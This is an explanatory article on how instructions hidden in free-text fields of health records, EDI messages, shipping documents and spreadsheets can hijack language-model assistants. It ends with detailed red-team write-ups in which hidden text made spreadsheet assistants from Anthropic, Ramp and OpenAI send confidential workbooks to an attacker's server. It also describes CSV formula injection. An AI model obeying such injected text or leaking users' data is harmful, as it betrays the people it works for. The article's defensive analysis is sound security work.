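# Instruction injection through structured industry data formats

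## What is instruction injection, and why does a data schema not prevent it?

Instruction injection is an attack on software built around a language model, in which the model follows text supplied as data as if it were a command. The text may arrive in a web page, an email, a PDF or a structured record. The structured records that companies and hospitals pass to language models include health records in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources, a standard for exchanging medical data), orders and invoices in EDI (electronic data interchange, the message formats companies use to trade by computer), shipping documents, loan files and spreadsheets. Public evidence about attacks through these formats is good for spreadsheets, moderate for health records and loan files, and very thin for EDI and shipping documents.

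Many of these formats have a schema, a published set of rules for which fields a record may have and what type of value each one holds. Ordinary software relies on schemas to keep malformed data out, but a record that passes its schema is not necessarily safe to give to a model, because the schema governs only the record's form. Instruction injection works through the meaning of the words in the record, which the model receives in the same stream as its instructions.

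### How a model's input is put together

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each stored as a number) and predicts how it continues. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running models, explains that this is also how chat models work. The operator's rules, the user's question and the model's reply all sit in one sequence, although chat products make them look separate. A program starts with a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for directives on how the model should act, "user" for what the person typed, and "assistant" for the model's replies. A template then turns the list into one run of tokens, usually adding control tokens to mark where each role's text starts or stops. These markers can differ even between chat models fine-tuned from the same base model, as an example in the guide shows. The roles are a convention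 that a model learns in training, and the underlying mechanism still only continues a sequence.

Retrieved records join this sequence when the model works as an agent, meaning a language model that can call tools, such as a database query or a payment function. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The input starts with only the system prompt, in which the developer describes the tools and sets guidelines. The user's request is added next. The model responds with a decision, such as looking up an order. The surrounding software runs the lookup, turns the stored record into text (serialisation), appends it to the input and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. From the first lookup onward, the model predicts from a single input that contains the developer's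 rules, the clerk's question and whatever a stranger typed into the record.

Only some of that text should carry authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for model behavior, names OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions and gives each instruction an authority level. Text that a tool returns ranks low. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the marker on tool text is intended to mean that the model should take the content into account but never obey it.

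Ye and colleagues then tested whether models keep track of the markers. They wrapped identical passages of neutral text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to identify each token's role from a model's internal activity alone. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. When the researchers applied the classifiers to real conversations, they still sorted text by how it sounded, even after the markers had been removed or swapped for wrong ones. Markers therefore offer weak protection, because the model treats them as one clue among several to where a passage came from, and whoever writes the passage controls some of the other clues.

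### Indirect prompt injection

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that reach a language model through content it reads, instead of through the user's request. Earlier work on manipulating these models had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In an indirect attack, the attacker only has to write something that the system will later retrieve, and needs no account on the system or contact with the victim. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat (which then ran on GPT-4), code-completion tools and their own test applications. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and expected the attacks to lead to data theft, fraud, intrusion into connected systems, the spread of malware, falsified summaries and loss of service. Mascellino (2026),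 in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had since found real phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants.

Instruction injection is the best-studied form of indirect prompt injection. (The class also includes agent data injection, in which text in an untrusted field passes for a trusted field or record while the model keeps doing the user's task.) Choi and colleagues define instruction injection by its effect on the output. In slightly simplified notation, let I stand for the instructions, D for the data and A for the text that the attacker adds:

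LLM(I, D + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, D)

The left side has A in the data, where the attacker put it, and the right side has A among the instructions, where the attacker has no access. The attack succeeds when the model's output is almost the same in both cases. The definition does not depend on how the text looks or which format carries it, so it applies to a customs form as well as to a web page.

A document can also lead a model to do extra work when its author has no hostile intent. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, a five-question algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. One version of the file contained a sixth problem that was not visible on the page but was present in the extracted text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but still solved the sixth problem correctly. This caused no harm, but the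 file had changed the task, and a teacher looking at the printed page could not have seen why.

### What a schema guarantees

Take an invented shipment record, which later sections use again. It has an identifier, a gross weight of 1,240 kg, a tariff code (the customs number for a type of goods), a consignee (the party that receives the goods), a delivery date and a remark. A parser, which is ordinary software that reads a format by exact rules, splits the record into six separate values, and a validator then compares each value with the schema:

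| Field | Value | What a schema can check |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment identifier | 20417 | It is present and is a whole number |
| Gross weight (kg) | 1240 | It is a number above zero |
| Tariff code | 841370 | It is an entry on the customs list |
| Consignee | Halden Pump Works | It is text of permitted length |
| Delivery date | 2026-12-14 | It is a real calendar date |
| Remark | Keep upright; call the dock before unloading | It is text of permitted length |

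The identifier, weight, tariff code and date are coded fields, which accept only a number, a date or an entry from a fixed list. A sentence in the weight field fails the check. The consignee and the remark are free-text fields, which accept arbitrary words, so the schema can check almost nothing in them.

This limit is part of how schemas work, so better-written rules would not remove it. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for the most common way of describing JSON records, defines a schema as a description of a set of documents. A validator decides whether a document belongs to that set. It treats a text value as a string of characters, and its result may depend only on the schema and the document. The draft leaves any comparison with outside sources to other software. A schema can therefore require that a weight be present and be a number, but it cannot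 establish that the crate weighs 1,240 kg, that Halden Pump Works exists, or that the remark is harmless.

FHIR has much richer rules but the same limit. According to HL7, which publishes the standard, validation covers a record's structure, how many times each element may occur, value types, medical codes, and rules that tie one field to another. HL7 warns that all its validation methods are "incomplete" because they can test only what a computer can calculate. Its example of a rule they cannot test is that the written narrative must contain all the clinically important content. Where methods disagree, a person who reads the record makes the final decision.

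HL7 gives security as a reason to validate narrative text in live systems. The validation is meant to keep out links to outside material and active content, such as scripts that a web browser would run. It lets a plain English sentence through because the sentence does nothing in a browser, but a language model may follow that sentence as an instruction.

The same shipment reaches a model as text, for instance like this:

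```
{"shipment_id": 20417, "gross_weight_kg": 1240,
 "tariff_code": "841370", "consignee": "Halden Pump Works",
 "delivery_date": "2026-12-14",
 "remark": "Keep upright; call the dock before unloading"}
```

The JSON record comes after the developer's rules and the clerk's question in the model's input. Its braces, field names, weight and remark all become tokens of the same kind. The validator's result is not included unless a developer adds it, and then it is also text. A capable model will usually recognise the record's structure because its training data included a lot of JSON, but it infers that structure, just as it infers the meaning of the remark.

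The remark is a harmless pair of commands addressed to whoever handles the crate. An assistant should repeat them to the clerk and include the phone call in an unloading plan if the clerk asks for one, but it should not phone the dock itself just because the record contains those words. Legitimate business data contains many such commands, including handling notes, dosage directions and payment terms, so a filter that removed everything phrased as an order would remove information people need. The schema does not record who wrote a sentence, for whom, or with what authority, and those facts, rather than the sentence's grammar, determine who is bound by it.

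### The comparison with SQL injection

Instruction injection resembles SQL injection, an attack known for nearly thirty years. Programs use the language SQL to query databases, and the attack is possible when a program builds a query by joining its own command to text that a visitor typed. If that text contains the right punctuation, the database reads the rest of it as another command. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection in 2022. He named it after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted content, as he explained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

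Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder, and sends the user's text separately as the value for that placeholder. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that this works because the database engine can never interpret the text as an instruction, whatever it contains. The engine uses exact rules to separate commands from values.

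In a September 2022 post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Willison wished for a language model interface that would take the instructions as one parameter and the data as others. Programmers now submit system text, user text and tool results as separate items, but the template joins them into one sequence, which ends the separation before the model processes them. Within days of naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

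David C reaches much the same view three years later. Inside a model, he writes, there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'", and he thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed in the way SQL injection can be. Training a model to favour its instructions, or marking parts of the input as data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He adds that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when a large share of websites already used databases but few of those sites had protected themselves, and that it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made it rare.

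How often the model's inference fails depends on who is attacking. Choi and colleagues measured an attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) of 0.0% to 0.7% for instruction injection against the best current agent defences. Ye and colleagues ran 100 ordinary injections against agents with access to a secret file, and at most 2% succeeded, except on one small model, where 26% did. But Ye and colleagues also cite tests in which human attackers, or automated methods that adapt to the defence, succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. The low figures describe attacks that someone has already tried, whereas a parameterised query's protection holds for every possible input.

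### When an injection does damage

If a model only drafts a summary for a reader who checks it against the record, a successful injection may waste a few minutes of the reader's time. The harm grows as the model gets more access and people let it make more decisions.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a set of three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. A freight company's assistant would meet all three if it read shipment records with a remark field filled in by outside parties, could look up customers' private contracts, and could send email. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. The third is harder to remove than it looks, since Willison counts any web request, even one that loads an image. He lists cases in more than a dozen commercial products between 2023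 and 2025 and notes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the outside communication, though the models could still be induced to follow injected instructions.

If a model scores loan applications or suggests a diagnosis, an attacker who wants a favourable decision only has to change the model's answer, without sending any data out of the system. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score each CV, where hidden text in one CV leads the model to approve the candidate.

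*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes mistaking data for commands from a second problem, in which untrusted data biases an agent's decision without giving any order. An agent that must judge a document has to let the document influence it, so slanted content can change the verdict, as when planted product reviews mislead a shopping agent. The paper writes the decision as J(q, d), where q is the user's query and d the untrusted data, and requires that J depend only on the parts of d that matter to the task. This second problem is not instruction injection, and perfectly separating instructions from data would not prevent it. A lender that achieved that separation could still be misled by false statements in a loan file.

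A system designer must still decide whether text in a record can trigger an action by itself. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) studied this in computer network maintenance, where agents read tickets and logs and can change the configuration of equipment. Its rule is that text in a ticket may describe an approval but does not create one. With three small, older models, and software that ran whatever action the model proposed, 82.5% of 240 attack attempts led to an unsafe action. When the software first checked a separate approval record that the attacker could not alter, none did, and every change with a genuine approval still went through. The models were equally susceptible to the attacks in both arrangements. Similarly, a remark in a shipment record may mention customs clearance, but the clearance itself exists only in the customs authority's system.

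David C also emphasizes limiting what the model can do, and says designers should assume that, at worst, an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. He cites a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant that has just read a remark from an unknown freight forwarder could do only what the company would let that forwarder do directly.

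## Which parts of these formats carry free text into a model?

To reduce an assistant's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it has just read, a company must know which parts of a record outsiders can write. Published specifications show much of this. FHIR, EDI, shipping documents and spreadsheets all have free-text fields as well as coded ones, and the free text often comes from someone other than the organisation that sent the record. A receiving system should treat all free text as untrusted, including text that nobody sees on a screen.

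### Health records in FHIR

FHIR divides a patient's history into resources, small records that each describe one thing, such as a prescription, a diagnosis or a lab result. Every value in a resource has a type, and some types are strict. A boolean must be "true" or "false", and an integer must match an exact pattern of digits. But HL7 allows a string to contain any sequence of up to 1,048,576 Unicode characters.

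Most kinds of resource can also have a narrative, which is a summary for human readers in simple web-page text. HL7 sets no length limit on narratives. They may contain text that a person wrote or edited and that isn't in the structured fields, and they often repeat details from other resources, such as who prescribed a drug. Some resources contain little except narrative because they came from an older system that stored each entry as a block of text.

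Each narrative has a status code. "Generated" means that software produced the text entirely from the structured data. "Additional" means that the text may contain other content, and HL7 warns that there is "no computable way" to tell which part is extra. A receiving system could accept only generated narratives, and MedCom, which sets rules for health messages in Denmark, requires senders to generate theirs from the record's own data. These measures offer limited protection because the sender fills in the status code, and even a correctly labelled generated narrative repeats whatever somebody typed into the structured fields. The draft of the next FHIR release lists no changes to the narrative.

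Many FHIR resources also have notes. A note must have text, but its author and date are optional. The author may be a member of staff, the patient, someone related to the patient, or an organisation, and can be recorded as just a typed name. Each hospital's access rules determine which of them can write to its records.

Even diagnoses and drugs, which have codes, come with free text. A prescription for the blood thinner clopidogrel can carry the number 309362 from RxNorm, a US catalogue of drug names, and a validator can check that the number is in RxNorm. A separate text field holds the drug's name as people write it, and the validator can check little about that text beyond its length.

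Attached documents bring in whole files. A coded field gives the file's media type, such as PDF, but HL7 describes attached content as "opaque to the healthcare model", meaning that FHIR's rules do not cover what is inside the file. HL7 also specifies no upper limit on the size of embedded files. Extensions, which are extra fields for data that the standard does not cover, can hold text too. Any implementer may define one, according to HL7's wording as reproduced by Medplum, a maker of health-record software. A hospital that lists only FHIR's standard text fields may therefore miss text in the extensions it uses.

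### EDI messages

An EDI message consists of segments, each a short run of values in a fixed order. North American companies mostly use a family of messages called X12, while UN/EDIFACT, a United Nations standard, is more common elsewhere. In both, quantities, dates, prices and currencies are coded fields. Names and addresses are free text, and both also have segments meant entirely for free text.

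X12 licenses its standard, but the EDI software company Stedi lists the limits for some X12 segments on three reference pages: *MSG Message Text*, *MTX Text* and *L5 Description, Marks and Numbers*. The US Defense Logistics Agency's *DLMS Data Dictionary* covers X12's note segment. GS1, the organisation that runs the retail barcode system, gives the limits for an EDIFACT freight-booking message in *Firm booking message* (2016).

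| Segment | What it is for | Longest text in one segment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| X12 NTE | Notes and special instructions | 80 characters | DLA |
| X12 MSG | Free-form messages | 264 characters | Stedi |
| X12 MTX | Large volumes of text | Two values of 4,096 characters | Stedi |
| X12 L5 (older release) | Cargo description beside a commodity code | 50 characters, plus 45 for the marks on the packages | Stedi |
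| EDIFACT FTX | Goods descriptions and special instructions | Five values of 512 characters | GS1 |

These limits apply to one segment, and messages can repeat segments. An invoice guide from GS1 Germany allows 99 free-text segments, or 253,440 characters, for each line of an invoice. Other organisations tighten the standard. The DLA allows 12 notes of up to 30 bytes each in one of its warehouse messages, for a total of 360 bytes. SARS's *CUSDEC*, the South African tax authority's guide to customs declarations, cuts a 70-character text field to 35. A company has to look up its limits in the guide it has agreed with each trading partner, because the general standard may allow far more or far less.

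The standards bodies discouraged free text long before language models read these messages. GS1 recommends against it in the booking message because it may interfere with automatic processing, and suggests that trading partners agree on standard texts and refer to them by code. For replies about health insurance benefits, X12 forbids insurers to put anything in a free-text message segment that a coded field could carry. In X12's *005010x279 MSG segment usages*, someone asked whether several sample messages broke this rule. X12 answered that the deductible, the place of treatment and the need for prior authorisation all had to go in coded fields, but a warning that benefits would fall by half without that authorisation could stay as text. Such rules reduce free text, but some has to remain for facts that have no code.

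Some organisations send structured data through a free-text field. The US Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) tells suppliers who submit quotes electronically to put each field of the quote in its own free-form message segment and to start the text with a three-digit number. An ordinary X12 validator can check only the length of that text, so the agency has separate validation rules for the values inside it.

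Some EDI messages consist mostly of words. NIST, the US standards institute, describes an X12 message for text that people will read, such as questions about an invoice or a proposal. GS1 describes an EDIFACT equivalent, the general message, in which each group of segments in the main part starts with a free-text segment.

Companies usually exchange EDI with partners they know, so a stranger is less likely to reach these fields directly. But a partner may pass on text that someone else wrote. For example, if a shop copies customers' order comments into its messages to a supplier, the supplier receives text from the public through a trusted connection.

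### Shipping documents and invoices

A bill of lading is a carrier's receipt for cargo, and often the document that entitles its holder to collect the goods. Different bodies publish electronic versions for different kinds of shipping. The guide *Bill of Lading (BoL)* lists the Digital Container Shipping Association (DCSA) for containers, the shipping association BIMCO for bulk cargo, and the freight forwarders' federation FIATA for transport that forwarders organise.

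The data definitions that DCSA shares across its formats require the customs code for a product to have 6 to 10 digits, the gross weight to be a number above zero, and a country to be a two-letter code. The description of goods and the shipping marks (the markings on the packages) are open text that the shipper supplies. The shared definitions set no maximum length for either, though a particular interface may. The carrier writes other text, including a note to the consignee of up to 500 characters, and another field with the same limit holds instructions for returning the container. DCSA's sample values for these two fields begin "Please also provide" and "Please place container", so text phrased as a request is normal there, as in the remark about calling the dock.

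A receiver cannot avoid instruction injection by refusing records that contain free text, because a format may require it. BIMCO (2022) lists 20 fields for an electronic bill of lading in bulk shipping, including a mandatory text description of the goods. It also asks for addresses in structured form but lets companies print them as unstructured text where a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay for the goods) requires it.

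Someone other than the issuer often writes the text of a shipping document. In DCSA's *Bill of Lading 3.0*, the shipper submits instructions, which the carrier uses to prepare a draft and then the final document. A bank or consignee that later gives the bill to an assistant receives it from the carrier, but the goods description may be in the shipper's words. A bank that judges the text safe because it trusts the carrier has not checked the shipper, who may have written it.

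Many of these documents are PDFs rather than structured records. DCSA notes that carriers normally issue a standard sea waybill (a similar receipt that cannot be transferred to a third party) as a PDF, and use JSON for the electronic version. Hapag-Lloyd's *Shipping instruction and House BL template* is a PDF form with spaces for the marks and the description of the goods, and shippers can add rows as needed. Other software then converts such pages into fields. According to Mindee's *Bill of Lading OCR*, the manual for one such product, the product takes PDFs or photographs and returns the shipper, consignee, items, ports and dates.

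The output of this software resembles an electronic bill of lading, but every value in it began as words or marks on a page. The software fills in the delivery date with whatever it reads in that part of the page, so the receiver has to check that the value is a date. In an electronic message, that check has usually been done already. PDF invoices have the same weakness, and the supplier writes everything on them, including the item descriptions, payment terms and any remarks.

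### Spreadsheets

Spreadsheets have the weakest rules of the four families. In a FHIR resource or an EDI message, the schema fixes the type of each value, but in a spreadsheet each cell has its own type. A column headed "Amount" can hold numbers in 400 rows and a sentence in the next. Excel can check typed values against a rule, but pasted values bypass the check. A cell can hold up to 32,767 characters. The column headings, which a model uses to interpret the numbers, are also ordinary text cells.

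An Excel workbook in the current XLSX format is a compressed folder of XML files that stores more than the visible cells. Comments are stored separately from the cells they refer to, along with the commenters' names. The contents of hidden sheets, rows and columns remain in the file. The file properties include free-text fields for a title, subject, keywords and description. The workbook also has sheet names and may have text boxes and chart titles. A CSV file, the plain-text alternative, has only the cells.

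How much of this reaches a model depends on the program that opens the file. The Python library openpyxl, for example, loads hidden sheets along with visible ones. It records which sheets are hidden, but a developer has to write code to check this. Another program may read only the first sheet and ignore comments and properties. A company that wants to know what its assistant receives therefore has to examine its own software as well as the file format.

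An ordinary workbook does not record who wrote each cell, so anyone who has edited it may have written any of them. The author named in the file properties can be misleading. For example, when an employee exports the responses to a web form, the file may name the employee as author even though members of the public wrote most of the cells.

### From the stored record to the prompt

Free text is a risk to a model only if the surrounding software passes it on. That software retrieves the data, selects which fields to include, and serialises them into the prompt, the input that the model receives.

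*Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and EHR Insights through LLMs* (Ehtesham, Singh and Kumar, 2025) describes an open-source system that connects an agent to a FHIR server of health records through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common method for linking models to outside tools and data. The user picks a patient and specifies whether the answer is for a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. The agent then requests the patient's conditions, medications, observations and procedures from the server, summarises each resource, and builds a prompt from the results. The example prompt is a few lines of plain text containing the patient's name, a list of conditions and a list of drugs, with list items separated by semicolons. The drug names come from the text field beside the code. The system's answers refer back to the original resources so that a clinician can check them. Ehtesham and colleagues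 demonstrated the system on synthetic patients. It is one design from June 2025, and hospitals may connect their servers differently.

A complete record is often too large for a model, so developers have to select parts of it. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026) cites an earlier finding that one patient's FHIR data can run to 800,000 lines of JSON. Pator's programs kept only prescriptions and removed their administrative fields, including the one that identifies who requested the drug. This is sensible for a model that only has to list medicines, but it also removes provenance, the record of where data came from, so the model receives the drug's name without any indication of who entered it. Selection can also help a system by leaving out free text that the task does not need.

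Pator wanted to know whether the choice of serialisation affects accuracy. He generated 200 synthetic patients and wrote out each one's prescriptions in four ways:

- raw JSON, with each prescription as a nested set of named fields
- a table, with one row per prescription and columns for the drug, code, status, date, dose and frequency
- a clinical narrative, with one sentence per prescription and the active drugs first, under their own heading
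- a timeline, with one line per prescription from oldest to newest

Five open-weight models, all released by the end of 2024, had to list the drugs that each patient was currently taking. Each model processed each patient in each form, which makes 4,000 runs. A drug counted as correct only if the model copied its name exactly. Pator scored the lists with F1, which combines precision P (the share of listed drugs that were right) with recall R (the share of the right drugs that the model listed):

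F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect list scores 1. The mean scores were as follows:

| Model (parameters) | Raw JSON | Table | Narrative | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | 0.636 | 0.683 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Mistral-7B (7 billion) | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.859 |
| BioMistral-7B (7 billion) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion) | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (70 billion) | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.874 |

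The narrative form scored best on every model of up to 8 billion parameters except BioMistral-7B, a medical model without training in following instructions, which produced no usable answers. On Mistral-7B, the narrative beat raw JSON by 0.19. Raw JSON scored best on the 70-billion-parameter model, but its lead over the narrative was not statistically significant. Long JSON histories did not fit into the smaller models, so Pator capped the JSON version at 100 prescriptions per patient, always keeping the active ones. This made the comparison slightly uneven.

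The study measured accuracy and included no attacks, so it does not show which form is safest. Its results do give a developer with a small model a reason to choose prose over JSON, but that choice has a security drawback. In JSON, quotation marks enclose each text value, and the software that writes the file marks any quotation mark inside the value so that a parser does not mistake it for the end. Pator's narrative puts the drug's name, its code, the date and the status into one sentence, separated by commas and parentheses, which a drug's name could also contain. Flattening a record in this way can remove the marks that separate fields, which matters for attacks in which text from one field passes for another.

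His results also indicate how often models make mistakes when nobody attacks them. The models left out drugs more often than they invented them, and the smaller ones did worse with long lists. Mistral-7B's recall fell from 0.96 for patients taking one drug to 0.24 for patients taking eleven. A missing drug in a summary is therefore weak evidence of tampering, at least with models of this size.

### What a person sees and what software extracts

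A person who checks an assistant's work usually looks at a page or a screen, while the model often works from text that software extracted from the file, and the two can differ. A PDF can contain both instructions for drawing the page and machine-readable text for searching and copying. Howard used this difference to plant the sixth problem in his algebra quiz. Neither assistant gave a sixth answer with the ordinary version.

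The text layer of the altered quiz also contained requests aimed at an AI, including one that involved a cryptographic signature. Neither assistant visibly complied with these, so both could distinguish some of the planted text from the real assignment. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, so his test gives no failure rate. He also did not know how either product processed the PDF internally.

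Invisible text also has ordinary uses. When an office scans a paper invoice, the software often adds a text layer behind the image so that staff can search for a supplier or an amount. Rejecting every PDF with invisible text would therefore block many legitimate documents, but a receiver that trusted the text layer would rely on words its staff had not read.

FHIR's design allows a clinician and a model to receive different information. HL7 requires that the narrative be safe to show on its own, and warns that people may never see data that is missing from it. A clinician may therefore read the narrative while a program such as Pator's passes only the structured fields to the model. The narrative and the fields are supposed to agree, but validation cannot guarantee it. HL7 also lets authors use strikethrough in a narrative, and a program that keeps only the words will pass on a crossed-out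 dose as if it were current. HL7 advises authors not to convey meaning through styling alone, which would prevent this error if everyone followed it.

In a spreadsheet, what a person sees can differ from what a program reads. A cell can display 1,240 but store 1,239.6 because its format rounds the number. A cell with a formula stores both the formula and the last result Excel calculated, and a program may extract either. If someone has hidden 30 rows of an expense sheet, the assistant's total includes rows an employee can't see, so the employee may think a correct total is wrong.

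## What attacks through spreadsheets have been documented?

### Formula injection in CSV files

Attackers used spreadsheets long before language models read them. In formula injection, also known as CSV injection, an attacker enters a formula where an application expects ordinary text, such as a name or a comment. The application later exports the data to a CSV file, and Excel or a similar program runs the formula when someone opens the file. These programs treat a value that starts with an equals sign as a formula. According to FlowingData's *Dangers of CSV injection* (2017), they do so even if the file marks the value as text.

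George Mauer described a typical case in *The Absurdly Underestimated Dangers of CSV Injection* (2017). Employees enter their hours in a time-tracking application and cannot see each other's entries. An administrator, who can see all of them, exports them to a CSV file and opens it in a spreadsheet program. If one employee has entered a formula that contacts an outside server, the program runs it and can send everyone's data to that employee without warning the administrator.

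Willison (2017) linked to Mauer's post and distinguished two kinds of harm. Some formulas could run commands on the victim's computer after a security prompt, which he expected most people to ignore. Others could silently send out the rest of the sheet, in both Google Sheets and Excel. OWASP's *CSV Injection*, a guide from a software security foundation, adds that a formula may exploit a flaw in the spreadsheet program.

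Software makers have never agreed on who should fix formula injection in CSV files. The entry *Improper Neutralization of Formula Elements in a CSV File* in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, places the fault in the application that saves the file. One vulnerability database listed 440 cases under that entry in July 2026. Google, in *CSV formula injection*, argues that a CSV file is plain text and that the programs that calculate formulas in it should apply the protection. It therefore does not treat reports of formula injection in its own exports as bugs. Karl, Bettels and colleagues (2025), in *Comma Separated Vulnerabilities*, found eight applications with risky code. In four of them, a user with few privileges could realistically attack a user with more.

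The newer attacks on AI assistants can use plain text instead of formulas. Suppose a freight company exports its shipment records, including the remarks, to a spreadsheet. In formula injection, the remark has to be a formula, which the spreadsheet program runs by fixed rules whether or not anyone uses AI. In instruction injection, the remark can be a plain sentence that the program only displays. An assistant that reads the sentence may act on it, for example by writing a formula itself. A check for formulas in the imported file would miss this attack. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* makes the same point about companies' protections against malicious macros (small programs stored in a workbook), which do not apply when the dangerous content is only text.

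### Claude for Excel

The three most detailed public demonstrations of attacks on spreadsheet assistants come from PromptArmor. In each one, an employee imports outside data into a workbook that contains a confidential financial model. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors AI features in its customers' software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such features are risky.

The first concerned Claude for Excel, an Anthropic add-in that reads the open workbook and edits its cells. Anthropic had already told people to use the add-in only with trusted spreadsheets in *Claude for Excel*, its help page for the limited preview of October 2025. It also reported there that its own tests had found situations in which an attacker could make Claude send out sensitive information or change financial records.

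PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes a test of the preview on November 18, 2025. The user copied a table of industry growth statistics containing hidden instructions into a separate sheet, then asked Claude to compare the company's figures with the industry's and produce a visualization. Claude inserted a formula that loads an image from the attacker's server, and added a summary of the confidential financial model to the image's web address. When Excel requested the image, it sent revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins to the attacker's server log.

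Claude asked for permission first. The request was labelled "Add visualization" and mentioned a range of cells, but it did not show the formula or the address, so a user who had just asked for a visualization had no reason to refuse. The October help page had already listed image formulas among the actions users could approve, so the failure was in the information shown in the approval request.

Excel has its own warning for workbooks that contact outside services, but it did not appear because the user had created the workbook on the same computer. PromptArmor lists four other situations in which Excel omits the warning, including when the user has marked the workbook as trusted.

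In some runs, Claude also accidentally removed the evidence. The image took a moment to load, so Claude mistook the empty cell for an error and put an ordinary chart over it. By then, the data had already left, and someone who reviewed only the finished workbook would have found no trace of the formula.

By the time PromptArmor tested the public beta on November 24, Anthropic had added a fuller warning for content that can contact outside addresses and had made a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the default. PromptArmor found Opus 4.5 much more resistant, but the attack still worked on the older Sonnet 4.5, which users could select. The new warning did not always appear, and it did not always show the complete address. PromptArmor suspected that a language model was deciding when to show the warning, which would mean that the safeguard could make the same kind of mistake as the assistant.

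Anthropic later changed the warning to a red screen that displays the full formula. By June 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* listed the types of function that trigger a confirmation, including those that load images or fetch outside data. The October 2026 version tells users they must confirm risky operations before Claude carries them out. It still advises them to use the add-in only with trusted spreadsheets.

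### Ramp's Sheets AI

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and finance software, offers a spreadsheet with a built-in assistant called Sheets AI. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes almost the same attack as in the Claude case. The user imported industry statistics that contained hidden instructions and asked the assistant to compare them with the company's model. The assistant then inserted an image formula that sent financial data to the attacker's server.

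The important difference was that Ramp's assistant could edit the spreadsheet without asking anyone, so one harmless request from the user was enough to leak the data. In the Claude case, an unusually cautious user could have stopped to ask what the visualization contained.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Ramp on February 19, 2026, and followed up twice. On March 14, Ramp confirmed that it had received the report and said it had arrived while the company was moving between disclosure programs. Ramp announced on March 16, 25 days after the first report, that it had resolved the issue. PromptArmor waited until April 29 to publish, according to AI Productivity's *Ramp's AI Spreadsheet Feature Can Be Tricked Into Leaking Your Financial Data*.

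In the reply that PromptArmor quotes, Ramp did not explain what it had changed, and PromptArmor does not describe a retest. Customers have to check with Ramp whether it now asks for approval, blocks outside addresses or relies on a more resistant model.

### ChatGPT for Google Sheets

The third demonstration, against OpenAI's ChatGPT for Google Sheets extension, did more damage because the assistant could run scripts, which are small programs written in Google's Apps Script language. The scripts had the permissions the user had granted to the extension, and these reached beyond the open workbook. The extension had more than 185,000 downloads within a month of its launch, according to PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*.

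A user imported an outside sheet and asked ChatGPT to help integrate its data into a financial model. Hidden text in the sheet led ChatGPT to run a script that the attacker controlled. The script copied the financial model to the attacker's server, found a link in it to a budgeting workbook and copied that too. It kept following links until it had taken 12 workbooks. ChatGPT's stop button did not interrupt a script that was already running.

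The attack required ChatGPT to make only one mistake. After that, ordinary code carried out the remaining steps, so it didn't matter whether the model would have recognized any of them as suspicious. The same kind of script could also cover the ChatGPT sidebar with an imitation controlled by the attacker, which could record the user's prompts or ask for a password.

The user had turned off the setting that lets ChatGPT apply edits automatically, but the script ran without their approval. Someone who turns off automatic edits would reasonably expect ChatGPT to ask before doing something more serious than changing a cell.

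In a public discussion of the report, one reader objected that the attacker had manipulated the user rather than the model, because the user in the demonstration had told ChatGPT to follow a workflow written in the imported sheet. That request probably made the attack easier by giving the sheet's text some authority. But office workers often follow steps written by someone else, and asking a program to update a financial model does not authorize it to copy other workbooks to a stranger's server.

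PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI on May 8, 2026. It received an automated reply, got no answer when it wrote again on May 12 and May 18, and published on May 25 while the flaw was still unfixed. A member of OpenAI's security team then wrote in the public discussion that the report had been missed in the company's disclosure process, and that OpenAI had now removed the model's ability to generate Apps Script code. He expected this to eliminate the risk to users. OpenAI was also reconsidering how it isolates the code its models run, and planned to review similar features in its other products.

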